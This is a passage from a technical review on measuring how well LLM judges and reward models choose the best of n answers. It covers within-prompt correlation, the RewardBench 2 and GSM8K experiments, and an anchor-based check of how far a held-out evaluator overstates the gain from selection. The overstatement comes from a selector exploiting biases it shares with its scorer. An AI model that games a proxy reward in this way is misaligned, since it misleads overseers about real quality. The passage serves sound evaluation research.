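To plant a bias of known size, a researcher could add a length bonus to the gold score before labeling, then judge the winners by the original score. This would show how much the planted bias inflates a held-out gain, but not how large the bias of real annotators is. The new study leaves testing with human preferences to future work.

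### Overall agreement and agreement within a prompt

Researchers who have ratings often check a judge by correlating its scores with them across all answers. This is the wrong check for best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's test on Chatbot Arena prompts, the overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels, so agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 to the overall correlation. If the judge's scores had been uncorrelated with the labels within prompts, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

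The judge, GPT-5, gave its top score to the best of four answers 31.6% of the time when ties were broken at random, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg then tested five judges on a common set of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
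| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The share of the possible gain is close to the correlation within prompts, as the normal model predicts, and differs from it by at most six percentage points. The overall correlation overestimates this share for every judge.

The choice of test answers can make the overall correlation even more misleading. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. Recalibrating the five judges' scores with a rising curve improved their overall correlations by about 23% on average, but left the gain from selection practically unchanged, because a rising curve cannot change the order of the answers.

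Asking a judge to compare answers instead of scoring each one can help, though not reliably. When GPT-5 had to say which of two answers was better, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible best-of-2 gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers, it captured 12% of the possible gain, compared with 26% when it scored them separately.

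The reference labels are a weak point in this study. Landesberg takes them from an earlier dataset without saying who or what produced them, and notes that they are only proxies for true quality. If a language model produced them, a judge that resembles that model would score well partly because it shares the model's errors.

### Selection graded by answer keys

Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics problems, where answer keys avoid that doubt. Each problem had 32 answers marked correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, so the overall correlation (0.38) was closer to the correlation within problems (0.30). The judge captured 30% of the possible gain.

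Malik and colleagues used answer keys and automatic checks on a larger scale in *RewardBench 2*. Their best-of-16 experiment with 113 reward models covered seven tests of mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge, programming and instruction following. A program can check the answers in six of the tests, while a language model judges those in the seventh, AlpacaEval 2.

The answers came from a fairly weak language model, chosen because stronger models got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. This limits how well the results transfer. A selector that reliably finds a weak model's few correct answers may be less useful when nearly all the answers are correct and the remaining errors are subtle.

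The correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 results comes from reward models that vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of them, including three very poor ones. Without those three, the correlation among the listed models is about 0.66, and some models with higher benchmark scores do worse in best-of-16. For example, one reward model scored 66.7 on the benchmark and 50.0 in best-of-16, while another scored 60.0 and 53.6. A benchmark therefore helps rule out bad selectors, but testing best-of-n selection directly is a better way to choose among good ones.

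Afrin and Shihab used GSM8K's answer key to test panels of reward models as selectors. Five reward models scored 32 answers per problem from a language model whose answers were correct only about 3% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The panel's choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than those of single models, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers by less.

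None of these experiments reports a held-out reward model's scores for the same winners. Malik and colleagues' data would suit this test well, because each of the 113 models could score the winners that the other 112 chose, and the answer keys would show how much each pairing overstated the gain.

### Comparing the held-out gain with the anchor's gain

A researcher can check an evaluator with the same comparison. For each prompt, the researcher draws a set of answers, lets the selector choose the winner, and picks another answer at random. The evaluator scores both answers for every prompt, and the anchor rates both for a random sample of prompts. Human raters should see the two answers in shuffled order, without knowing which one the selector chose. The gain is the winners' average score minus the random answers' average score. On the sampled prompts, the evaluator's gain minus the anchor's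 gain estimates how much the held-out score overstates the improvement from selection.

Random noise in the ratings distorts the residual correlation but does not bias this difference. A rater's error is as likely to favor the winner as the random answer, as long as it is unrelated to the selector's score, so one anchor is enough. The comparison fails if the raters overrate the same features as the selector, because the anchor's gain is then also too high.

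With an answer key, the researcher can convert a gain in the held-out evaluator's score into a gain in accuracy by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect random answers to the same prompt. If the evaluator scores correct answers 2 points higher on average, a gain of 0.6 points corresponds to a rise in accuracy of 30 percentage points. If accuracy on the key rises by only 20 percentage points, the evaluator overstates the gain by half.

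A curve fitted the other way, to predict quality from the evaluator's score, also shrinks the scores to allow for the evaluator's private error. That error does not inflate the held-out gain, so the gain needs no such correction. In the worked example, the curve would turn a held-out gain of 1.24 into 0.62, well below the true gain of 0.88.

With noisy human ratings, the unit conversion needs two independent ratings per answer. The slope of the evaluator's score against the rating is usually calculated by dividing their covariance by the variance of the rating. Rating noise increases that variance and makes the slope too small. In the worked example, noise with variance 0.5 would halve the slope and change the held-out gain to 2.47, which would be a false alarm. Dividing by the covariance between the two ratings instead of the variance gives the correct slope.

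The check takes a manageable number of ratings, particularly at large n. The next table uses the worked example, with one rating per answer and a rating error variance of 0.5, and assumes the unit conversion is known.

| n | Overstatement | Prompts needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 187 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 63 |
| 64 | 0.47 | 36 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 25 |

A study of this size would still miss the overstatement about half the time, so two or three times as many prompts would be sensible. Simple preferences carry less information than graded ratings, so they require more prompts. For WebGPT at n = 64, for example, the estimate was about 230 comparisons.

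Repeating the comparison at several values of n helps to identify the kind of error. In the normal model, the held-out gain exceeds the anchor's gain by the same factor at every n. If the factor grows with n, the selector and evaluator probably overrate the same rare answers. If the anchor's gain falls while the held-out gain rises, selection is making the answers worse and the evaluator's scores don't show it. The largest n tested should be at least as large as the n used in practice.

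The ratings can also correct the result. Subtracting the average gap in the rated sample from the held-out gain on all prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the anchor's gain, even if the unit conversion is slightly off. How much this reduces the number of ratings needed depends on how closely the evaluator follows the anchor. In the worked example at n = 16, the best version of the correction needs only about a fifth fewer ratings than averaging the ratings alone.

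Savings can be much larger for ranking whole systems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjusted a cheap judge's scores using trusted labels for 5% of the data. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, they ranked pairs of five systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Confidence intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true value, while the adjusted intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

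They also used a few trusted labels for each system to check whether the adjustment still held for that system. It failed for one system, which they had designed to be adversarial, and the method then gave no estimate. Best-of-n needs the same check, because an adjustment that works for random answers may fail for winners, and one that works for one selector's winners may fail for another's. Each new selector, language model or larger n therefore needs some fresh ratings.
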